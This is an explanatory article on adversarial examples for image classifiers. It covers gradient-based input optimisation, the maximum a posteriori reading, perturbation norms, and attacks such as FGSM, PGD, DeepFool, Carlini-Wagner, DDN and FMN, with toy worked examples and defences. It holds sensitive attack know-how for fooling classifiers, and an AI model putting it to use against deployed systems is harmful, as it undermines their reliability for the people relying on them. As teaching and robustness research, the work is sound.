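# Optimising a classifier's input toward a target label: projected gradient attacks and their reading as maximum a posteriori inference

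## What does it mean to optimise a classifier's input?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which contain many adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights using many images that people have already labelled. After training, the weights normally stay the same and only the images change.

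Optimising a classifier's input means keeping its trained weights fixed and adjusting an image's pixel values in small steps that raise the probability of a chosen label. Often the classifier's answer changes while the image still looks the same to a person. Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces cases against simple spam filters back to 2004. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that deep networks have the same weakness.

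The blog post *Input Optimization* likens the calculation to "maximum a-priori inference", presumably meaning maximum a posteriori inference, a standard way of choosing the most probable explanation of some data. Both the attack and this statistical reading start from what a classifier computes.

### From pixels to probabilities

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, treats each image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and so as a point in 784-dimensional space. The set of all such points is the pixel box.

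The last layer of the network produces one number for each label. These numbers, the logits a₁, …, aₙ, can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(j | x) = exp(aⱼ(x)) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ(x))

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. With two labels, the only difference is s(x), the logit of the target label t minus the logit of the other label. This is the log-odds of the target, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other label's, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function p(t | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x))). At s(x) = 0 the two labels are equally probable.

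A loss function expresses how far the output lies from the desired one. Classifiers usually have the cross-entropy loss, −Σᵢ yᵢ log p(i | x), where yᵢ is the probability that label i ought to receive. If the desired answer is the single label t, then yₜ is 1 and all the other yᵢ are 0 (a "one-hot" vector). Only one term survives:

loss = −log p(t | x)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when the target's probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

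A toy classifier makes it possible to check all this by hand. Its inputs have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two labels, and the log-odds of the target are

s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5

The optimisation starts from the source input (0.5, 0.5), a pair of mid-grey pixels. At this input, s = 1.5 − 2 − 1.5 = −2, so p(t | x) = 0.119 and the loss is 2.13. The classifier therefore assigns the alternative label a probability of 88%, and we assume this label is correct.

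### Two gradients of the same loss

The gradient of the loss states how quickly the loss changes as each of a set of numbers changes. In training, those numbers are the weights θ. The images stay fixed, and each step moves the weights a little way against the gradient, θ ← θ − η∇_θ loss, where η is the step size. In input optimisation the weights stay fixed and the image moves:

x ← x − η∇ₓ[−log p(t | x)]

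Backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer from the output backwards, can give the gradient with respect to either the weights or the input. In Fleuret's course material *Optimizing inputs*, the code for an attack looks much like ordinary training code, except that the optimiser receives the image instead of the weights. The input gradient also has uses besides attacks. For example, Hanada describes the saliency map, which plots how sensitive a label's score is to each pixel and so shows which parts of a picture matter for the decision.

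The toy classifier illustrates the difference between the two gradients. Its log-odds s are a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w = (3, −4), plus a constant. At the source input (0.5, 0.5), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)x, or (−0.44, −0.44). A training step with η = 0.1 would shift the weights to about (3.04, −3.96) and so change the classifier's output for nearly every input. The gradient with respect to the input is −(1 − p)w, or (−2.64, 3.52). A step with the same η moves the input to about (0.764, 0.148), where s = 0.20 and p(t | x) = 0.55, so the predicted label changes without any change to the classifier.

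With more than two labels, the direction of an input step is ∇aₜ − Σᵢ p(i | x)∇aᵢ. The step raises the target's logit relative to the average of all the logits, weighted by their current probabilities. Once p(t | x) is close to 1, the two terms nearly cancel and the image almost stops changing. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe a variant that follows the gradient of the target's logit alone and stops as soon as that logit is the highest.

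### From one digit to another

*Input Optimization* trains a classifier on rotated MNIST images, fixes its weights, then optimises an example of each digit toward each of the ten labels and shows the results in a grid. The objective is the cross-entropy loss alone, with no term to keep the image near its starting point.

Some runs produced a recognisable new digit. Almost every run toward the label 0 ended in an image that a person would read as a zero, whatever the starting digit. Other runs ended in shapeless blobs. Along the diagonal of the grid, where the starting digit already had the target label, the images hardly changed, as expected from the vanishing gradient.

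An image can also stay nearly the same when the target is a different digit, which is the case that matters for security. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) shows MNIST digits with small gradient perturbations that look identical to the originals at first glance. When the perturbations were magnified tenfold, a 2 lost its lower right corner and became a 7, a 3 grew into an 8, and a 6 lost one part and gained another until it resembled a 5. For these digits, at least, the invisible and visible changes differed only in size. But these are only a handful of pictures, and the grid comes from a single small classifier, so neither source shows how common each outcome is. *Through a Steerable Lens* (2025), which also used MNIST, reports that plain gradient ascent on pixels often adds noise, or brightens or darkens the whole image.

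Optimising the input to a photograph classifier can produce an unrecognisable image that the classifier labels with extreme confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) started from the average image of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, added a little noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen label a probability of 99.99%. Most of the resulting images looked like nothing in particular.

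The same procedure can therefore produce a new digit, a blob or an image that has barely changed. The loss can be low in all three cases, so we need something other than its value to explain why the results differ.

Part of the difficulty is that p(t | x) measures how well a label fits a given image, not how likely that image is to occur. Fleuret illustrates this with human height. Almost no man is three metres tall, but under a simple statistical model of heights, a three-metre person would be even more likely to be male than a two-metre person would. A search for the height that is most certainly male would therefore keep going up, past the height of every real man. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes a similar drift for support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. Gradient descent can move into regions that contain no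 data, where training has done little to determine the output.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Statistics has terms for combining evidence with what was plausible beforehand. Suppose that a coin from someone's pocket lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. Hanada uses this result to explain likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown quantity. If q is the coin's chance of landing heads, the likelihood is 1140q¹⁷(1 − q)³. The value of q that makes the data most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate, is 0.85, where the likelihood is 0.243. For a fair coin, the likelihood is only 0.00109.

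Most people would still hesitate before accusing the owner, because nearly all coins are fair. A prior expresses that knowledge as a probability for each hypothesis before anyone tosses the coin. Suppose one coin in 1,000 is a trick coin with q = 0.85 and the rest are fair. Multiplying likelihood by prior gives 0.243 × 0.001 = 0.000243 for the trick coin and 0.00109 × 0.999 = 0.00109 for the fair one. Dividing both products by their sum gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the tosses. It is about 18% for the trick coin and 82% for the fair coin.

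The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the hypothesis with the highest posterior. Here it is the fair coin, even though the likelihood favours the trick coin by more than 200 to 1. The answer depends on the prior. If one coin in 100 were a trick coin, the trick hypothesis would have a posterior of 69% and become the MAP estimate.

In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

log posterior = log likelihood + log prior + constant

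The MAP estimate therefore maximises two terms together, the second of which lowers the score of hypotheses that were implausible from the start. When the unknown quantity is continuous, the posterior is a density and the MAP estimate is its highest point. In both cases the estimate is a single answer, so in the coin example it leaves out the remaining 18% of the posterior probability, which might matter to the coin's owner.

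### Attacks and the size of a change

An adversarial example is a modified input that the classifier gets wrong even though its correct label has not changed. In the digit grid, only the image that still shows a 3 but is labelled 8 fits this definition. If optimisation turns the 3 into a proper 8, the classifier is right to return 8. A blob doesn't fit either, because it has no correct label. The difference between the modified input and the source input is the perturbation, δ.

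NIST distinguishes targeted attacks, which seek one label the attacker has chosen, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. An untargeted attack can increase the loss of the correct label, which pushes the image away from that label without steering it toward any other. Fleuret did this with AlexNet, an early image network, on a photograph of a Weimaraner, a hunting dog. After two steps the network labelled the image "Labrador retriever", after five "brush kangaroo" and after seven "sundial". The final perturbation was about 1% of the size of the image, and the picture still looked like the same dog.

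Computing an input gradient directly requires white-box access. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines this as knowledge of the model's architecture and weights; NIST's broader definition also includes the training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but this can be enough for an attack. Hanada took an MNIST 6, proposed small random changes, and kept each one that brought the image closer to a particular 8 without changing the classifier's answer. The final image resembled the 8, but the classifier still labelled it a 6.

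To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a measure of size. Four are common:

- L0 is the number of pixels that change.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Lecture notes from MIT name L2 and L∞ as the usual choices for limiting a perturbation. The measures can rank the same changes very differently, as simple arithmetic shows:

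| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy classifier: the gradient step (0.264, −0.352) | 2 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| MNIST image: every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| MNIST image: one pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint change to the whole MNIST image is ten times smaller than the single switched pixel under L∞, but almost three times larger under L2. None of these measures is a model of human sight. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that moving a whole picture by one pixel is practically invisible but can produce a large L2 distance. Whichever measure an attacker uses, the result must also stay inside the pixel box, because an image can't have a pixel value of −0.3 or 1.4.

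The best-known defence brings input optimisation into training. In adversarial training, the developer looks for weights that do well on the worst permitted version of each training image:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here y is the correct label and the permitted δ are those below a chosen size. For each batch of images, training first takes several gradient steps on the inputs, usually by projected gradient descent, and then updates the weights on the modified images with their original labels. With T input steps, a batch takes T + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. This produces a robust classifier, meaning one trained to keep its predictions unchanged under small perturbations. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have proved resilient, but says that it usually somewhat reduces accuracy on unmodified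 images. Mucsányi and colleagues add that networks with little capacity gain almost nothing from it when the training attack is strong.

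## How is the attack stated as an optimisation problem?

The digit grid came from lowering the loss alone, so nothing kept an image near its source input. An attacker also wants a small perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) writes the attack as a problem with two objectives, the loss and the norm of the perturbation. Lowering the loss makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label but takes a larger perturbation, so no single perturbation is best for both objectives and the attacker has to decide how to combine them.

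### Three ways to combine two aims

Let ℓ(x, t) be a loss that falls as the classifier favours the target label t, such as −log p(t | x). Let ‖δ‖ₚ be the size of the perturbation under the norm Lₚ. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε on the size and makes the loss as low as possible within it:

minimise over δ: ℓ(x₀ + δ, t)
subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x₀ + δ in the pixel box

A minimum-norm attack treats the label as the requirement and the size as the quantity to reduce:

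minimise over δ: ‖δ‖ₚ
subject to label(x₀ + δ) = t and x₀ + δ in the pixel box

A penalised attack adds the two aims together, with a weight λ > 0 as the price of size:

minimise over δ: ℓ(x₀ + δ, t) + λ‖δ‖ₚ
subject to x₀ + δ in the pixel box

For an untargeted attack on an image with correct label y, the first and third statements use −ℓ(x₀ + δ, y) in place of ℓ(x₀ + δ, t). In the second statement, the requirement becomes label(x₀ + δ) ≠ y.

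*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes the fixed-budget problem as the easiest to handle. Both of its constraints concern only δ, so an algorithm can step along the gradient and then return to the nearest allowed point, as projected gradient descent does. The minimum-norm problem has a constraint on the network's output, and there is no simple way to find the nearest point that a network labels t.

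A minimum-norm attack gives more information than a fixed-budget attack, which needs a new run for each ε. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that one minimum-norm run records how far each image had to move, and so yields the classifier's accuracy under attack at every budget.

### The shortest way to the boundary

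The toy classifier is simple enough that the minimum-norm problem can be solved exactly. The classifier's log-odds, s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5, equal −2 at the source input (0.5, 0.5), so the perturbation must raise s by 2, called the margin, to reach the boundary where the two labels tie.

How much a budget of ε can raise s depends on the norm. Under L∞, both pixels can change by ε at once. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ then adds 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. Under L1 the two changes share the budget, so it is best to spend all of it on x₂, which has the larger weight, for a gain of 4ε. Under L2 the best direction is that of the weights w = (3, −4), and the gain is 5ε, since w has length 5. Setting each gain equal to 2 gives the distance to the boundary:

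| Size of δ measured by | Gain in s per unit of budget | Smallest distance | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (0.286, −0.286) |
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (0.24, −0.32) |
| L1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

The gains in the second column are themselves norms of w. The L∞ distance uses the L1 norm of the weights, the L1 distance uses their L∞ norm, and L2 is paired with itself. Such pairs are called dual norms, and their exponents satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality states that w·δ ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ for any two vectors. To reach the boundary, w·δ must equal the margin m, so ‖δ‖ₚ is at least m/‖w‖_q. The perturbations in the table attain this bound, which gives the general rule:

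distance to the boundary = margin / dual norm of the weights

The rule does not account for the pixel box. In the toy example the box does not change the solutions, but the L1 solution reaches the boundary of the box at x₂ = 0, so any further gain would have to come from x₁.

A neural network has no single weight vector, but near any given image it behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient of the margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an untargeted attack on this approximation. It repeats four steps:

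1. For every label other than the original one, compute the difference between its logit and the original label's logit, and the gradient of that difference.
2. Divide the size of each difference by the dual norm of its gradient, which estimates the distance to that label's boundary.
3. Move to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new position.

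The procedure can end exactly on a boundary, so the attack multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 at the end. On the toy classifier, a single step gives the perturbation (0.24, −0.32), and the extra 2% brings s to 0.04, just inside the target's region.

On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.19% of the image's norm. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in one step, needed 4.7% to mislead the network on 90% of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. At each step it moves toward the boundary that appears closest from the current position, which can be the wrong choice when the boundary is curved.

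### The first attack on deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the targeted minimum-norm problem but found it too hard to solve exactly. They instead solved the penalised problem for different values of c, the weight on the size of the perturbation, with cross-entropy as the loss. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients while keeping every variable within its limits.

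The toy classifier illustrates this search. With cross-entropy and an L2 penalty, the optimum lies where 1 − p(t | x) = λ/5, as long as the pixel box does not interfere. At λ = 4, the weight is too high, and a perturbation of size 0.12 raises the target's probability to only 0.2. At λ = 1.5, the attack succeeds, but its perturbation of size 0.57 is larger than necessary. At λ = 2.5, the perturbation has size 0.4 and ends on the boundary. The paper describes a search for the smallest workable c, but since c multiplies the size term, the closest example should come from the largest value that still succeeds.

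Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet labelled all the photographs modified to fool it "ostrich". Over 64 of them, the average distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel) was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

On MNIST, two networks with two hidden layers each had test errors of about 1.6%. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced their accuracy to zero. Multiplying by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, converts these figures to L2 norms of about 1.6 and 1.8. Random noise was far less harmful, and a network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable.

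The perturbations also affected networks they were not designed for, though much less than the original network. In one test, the researchers trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training data. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the examples made for the first. When the researchers increased the distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

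### Which solutions a penalty can reach

Szegedy and colleagues note that their penalty method would be exact if the loss were convex, but is only an approximation for neural networks. For any loss, the two formulations are still related in one direction, since a solution δ* of the penalised problem also solves the fixed-budget problem whose budget is the size of δ*. If another perturbation within that budget had a lower loss, its penalised sum would also be lower, because its size is no greater, and δ* would not solve the penalised problem. By the same argument, δ* is the smallest perturbation that achieves its own value of the loss.

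The converse can fail. Let V(ε) be the lowest loss available within a budget ε. A penalised attack minimises V(ε) + λε, and its solution lies where a straight line of slope −λ touches the graph of V from below. If part of the graph bulges upwards, no such line can touch it there, so no value of λ gives the solutions on that part.

This happens even with the toy classifier if the loss is 1 − p(t | x) instead of −log p(t | x). For a fixed budget the change makes no difference, because both losses fall as the target's probability rises. With an L2 budget of 0.4, the best perturbation is still (0.24, −0.32). The penalised attack never finds it:

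- At size 0 the loss is 0.881, so the penalised sum is 0.881.
- At size 0.4 the loss is 0.5, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.4λ.
- At size 0.583 the loss is 0.286, so the sum is 0.286 + 0.583λ.

The middle option beats the first only if λ is below 0.95 and beats the last only if λ is above 1.17, so no value of λ selects it. As λ falls, the optimum jumps from no change to a perturbation of about 0.58, skipping every size in between. Cross-entropy avoids this gap because its trade-off curve for this classifier is convex. For a deep network, the curve is not guaranteed to be convex with either loss.

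The penalty also encodes an assumption about which perturbations are acceptable. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) observe in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* that a squared L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centred on the source image.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalised form but reconsidered each of its parts. They put the weight c on the loss instead of the size, so their c plays the role of 1/λ. For the L2 norm, their attack solves

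minimise over u: ‖x′ − x₀‖₂² + c·f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(u) + 1)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ aᵢ(x′) − aₜ(x′), −κ )

The function f is a margin loss computed from the logits aᵢ. It subtracts the target's logit from the highest other logit, so it is positive while any other logit exceeds the target's. The constant κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest other logit, and beyond that point only the size term contributes to the objective.

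Optimising over u keeps every pixel in the valid range, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1 and so x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever value u takes. The attacker can then use any ordinary optimiser. Carlini and Wagner also considered clipping pixels to the valid range after each step, but warn that this can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Another option was to clip inside the loss, but then a pixel pushed well beyond its limit has a gradient of zero, which gives the optimiser no information about how to bring it back.

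Carlini and Wagner state without proof that some value of c makes the penalised optimum match the minimum-norm solution. For a margin loss with κ = 0, this holds under a fairly mild condition, even if the trade-off curve is not convex. The condition is that, for some fixed k > 0, the lowest margin loss at every budget ε below the minimum distance ε* is at least k(ε* − ε). With an unsquared norm and c = 1/k, the penalised sum at any smaller size is at least ε + (ε* − ε) = ε*, so no smaller perturbation has a lower sum than the minimum-norm solution. The toy classifier meets the condition. With the squared norm that the attack uses, any c of 0.16 or more gives a perturbation of exactly 0.4, whereas cross-entropy gives that size only at one particular weight.

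Gradient descent doesn't always find the optimum, so the value of c matters more in practice than in this argument. A large c makes the first steps follow whichever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of the perturbation's size. In a trial on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were then larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, running a full optimisation at each value. They also start from several random points near the source image, in case one run gets stuck.

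With randomly chosen targets, the attack reached the target label every time, with an average L2 perturbation of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, an L∞ version could change a photograph's label to any other by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

### Cross-entropy, margins and ratios

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases. With random targets and the tanh variable, cross-entropy and the margin loss both succeeded every time, but the average L2 perturbation was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the margin loss. Three losses built directly on the softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases.

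The gradients explain much of this. For two labels, with ∇s as the gradient of the log-odds, the three kinds of loss give:

| Quantity the attack minimises | Size of its gradient | Where the gradient is small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p(t), a probability loss | p(t)(1 − p(t))·‖∇s‖ | Wherever the classifier is confident |
| −log p(t), targeted cross-entropy | (1 − p(t))·‖∇s‖ | After a confident success |
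| log p(y), untargeted cross-entropy | (1 − p(y))·‖∇s‖ | At the start, if the classifier is confident in y |
| −s, the margin before its cut-off | ‖∇s‖ | Only where the logits themselves are flat |

At the toy source input, the targeted cross-entropy gradient is about 7.4 times as long as the untargeted one, although both lead to the same change of label. Rony and colleagues explain that no single step size suits the whole search, because a trained network often gives the correct label a probability close to 1, so the loss starts very low and then grows by several orders of magnitude.

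Carlini and Wagner report that the average gradient of the loss rose from about 2⁻²⁰ near the source image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight c large enough to start the search was about a million times too large at the end. They use this to explain the drawbacks of both cross-entropy and a probability loss. The formulas support this explanation for the probability loss, but targeted cross-entropy has its full gradient at the start. Cross-entropy's drawback in a penalised attack is more likely that it keeps decreasing as confidence in the target rises, even after the label has changed.

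Rounding is a further problem when a network's logits are very far apart, because a 32-bit program may round the target's probability to 0 and the correct label's to 1. For example, multiplying the toy classifier's log-odds by 100 makes the target's probability at the source input about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number. A program that computes softmax first and then the loss can lose the gradient entirely, even though the exact gradient is not zero. The margin loss avoids this problem because it doesn't use softmax.

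Cinà and colleagues list a third common choice, the difference of logits ratio, which divides one difference between logits by another. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, but it multiplies a margin loss by 100, so c must shrink to compensate.

### The test on defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was a defence whose effect depended largely on the size of the logits. The developer trains a first network with a modified softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature. The developer then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first network's output probabilities, also at temperature T, and sets T back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

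In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that defensive distillation worked against the fast gradient sign method as well as the Jacobian-based attack used in its original evaluation. According to Carlini and Wagner, attack success had fallen from 95% to 0.5% in earlier tests.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the defence with T = 100 and measured the logits. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. During training, the distilled network learned to make its logits about 100 times larger to offset the division by T. Once T returned to 1, the softmax saturated, and the gradients needed by existing attacks rounded to zero.

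Carlini and Wagner had shown in a short earlier paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), that reducing the softmax inputs, along with two minor changes, let a standard attack reach its target on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their new attacks used the logits directly and succeeded on every image. With random targets, distillation raised the average L2 perturbation needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method effective against the distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner say they do not know why.

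### Adjusting the budget instead of the weight

The search over c is expensive, and a value that suits one image may not suit the next. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no penalty. It keeps a current budget ε, starting at 1, and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to a chosen length and add it to the perturbation. Rescaling removes the problem of gradients that vary greatly in size.
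2. Check whether the previous image already had the desired wrong label. If so, multiply ε by 1 − γ; if not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation so that its L2 norm is exactly ε.
4. Cut any pixel outside the valid range back to its limit.

After a fixed number of steps, the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found. On the toy classifier with γ = 0.05, the perturbation has the right direction from the first step, so only its size needs adjusting. The budget falls below 0.4 at step 20 and then moves back and forth across the boundary. Each decrease followed by an increase multiplies the budget by 1 − γ² = 0.9975, so by step 51 the best perturbation has size 0.4007.

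Pintor and colleagues extended this idea to the L0, L1 and L∞ norms in their Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack. Until it finds a first adversarial example, FMN uses the distance rule to set the budget to the perturbation's current size plus the current margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. In the toy case, the first estimate is exactly 0.4. FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin, reduces γ during the run, and allows a perturbation to be smaller than the budget. They argue that DDN's constant rescaling hinders the search under norms that favour changing only a few pixels. They report smaller perturbations and faster convergence than existing L0, L1 and L∞ attacks, and results comparable to the best L2 attacks.

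Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the two older methods in untargeted L2 attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset:

| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: mean L2 | MNIST: gradients per image | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: mean L2 | ImageNet: gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | 100% | 1.396 | 54,007 | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 |
| DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 98 | 98.5% | 0.380 | 41 |
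| DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.424 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.362 | 1,000 |

The averages cover successful attacks only, which makes DeepFool look better than it was on MNIST, where it failed on about a quarter of the images. Carlini and Wagner's attack still found the smallest perturbations on MNIST, by a few per cent, but it took several hundred times as much computation as a 100-step DDN run. On ImageNet its perturbations were about 30% larger than those from 1,000 steps of DDN, even though it used more than 20 times as many gradient computations. So even a minimum-norm attack that uses a lot of computation gives only an upper limit on the true minimum distance.

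## How does projected gradient descent find the perturbation?

To solve the fixed-budget problem, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a gradient step as if there were no constraints, then moves the result to the nearest point allowed by the pixel box and the norm ball, the set of perturbations no larger than the budget. For a source input x₀, a target label t and a budget ε, the attack works as follows:

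1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ in the norm ball and cut any pixel of x₀ + δ outside the pixel box back to its limit. Some versions start at δ = 0 instead.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓℓ(x₀ + δ, t), by backpropagation.
3. Change δ by a step of size α in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Which direction this is depends on the norm.
4. Project: replace δ with the nearest perturbation that lies in the norm ball and keeps x₀ + δ in the pixel box.
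5. Stop if the classifier now returns t, or after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise return to step 2.

An untargeted attack takes steps that increase the loss of the correct label y, so it is projected gradient ascent, although it is still called projected gradient descent. To test only whether the label can change, the attack can stop at the first success. Adversarial training needs inputs with a high loss, so it usually runs all the steps.

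We can run the loop on the toy classifier, whose log-odds are s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5. The L∞ budget is 0.3, the step size is 0.2, and the loop starts at the source input. Under L∞, the steepest step moves every pixel by the full 0.2, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

| Stage | Input | Log-odds s | p(t \| x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source input | (0.5, 0.5) | −2 | 0.119 |
| After the first step | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.6 | 0.354 |
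| Second step, before projection | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.690 |
| Second step, after projection | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.525 |

The second step exceeds the budget, so the projection cuts both changes from 0.4 to 0.3. The label still flips. A third step would move the input to (1, 0), and the projection would return it to (0.8, 0.2).

### From one step to many

The simplest attack of this family takes a single step as large as the whole budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

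untargeted: x = x₀ + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x₀, y))
targeted: x = x₀ − ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x₀, t))

The formula comes from replacing the loss with its linear approximation at the source input. If the loss were linear, the best perturbation in the L∞ ball would move every pixel up or down by ε, whichever helps the attack more. Finding this perturbation requires one gradient computation.

For logistic regression, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the pixels, the single step is exact. The toy classifier is a logistic regression, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 goes straight to (0.8, 0.2). Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The same step fooled a multi-layer MNIST network 89.4% of the time, which they took as a sign that deep networks behave nearly linearly. But Carlini and Wagner point out that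 FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation.

A deep network's gradient changes with the input, so the best direction at the source input may be poor by the end of a long step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took repeated steps with a small α and computed a new gradient each time. After every step they clipped each pixel to within ε of its source value and to the valid range. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, they used α = 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb so that the perturbation could reach the edge of the ε-ball with a manageable amount of computation.

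Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Google's Inception v3 network. The single step halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 out of 255. Larger budgets had little further effect until about 32, beyond which the perturbation began to make the images unrecognisable to people too. The repeated version lowered accuracy more than the single step at budgets below 48. A targeted variant, which aimed for the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the source image, made the network misclassify most images at fairly small budgets.

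Their iterative method is what most later work calls PGD under L∞, except for its starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) added a random start in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and restarted the attack from many points to explore more of the ball.

### The steepest step under each norm

Near the current input, a small step v changes the loss by about g·v. The steepest step of size α is the one that makes this change as negative as possible:

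minimise over v: g·v
subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ α

This is the same calculation as the distance to a linear boundary, with the gradient in place of the weights.

The best step therefore changes every pixel by α under L∞, points directly opposite the gradient under L2, and changes only the pixel with the largest |gᵢ| under L1.

| Norm | Steepest step | Toy classifier, α = 0.2 | Gain in s |
|---|---|---|---|
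| L∞ | −α · sign(g) | (0.2, −0.2) | 1.4 |
| L2 | −α · g/‖g‖₂ | (0.12, −0.16) | 1.0 |
| L1 | α on the largest coordinate, against its sign | (0, −0.2) | 0.8 |

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, used all three steps to make training examples two years before Mądry and colleagues did. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for L∞ and L2, a single step of size ε comes within an error of order ε² of the best perturbation in the ball. Halving the step therefore cuts the possible error to about a quarter, which favours many short steps over one long step.

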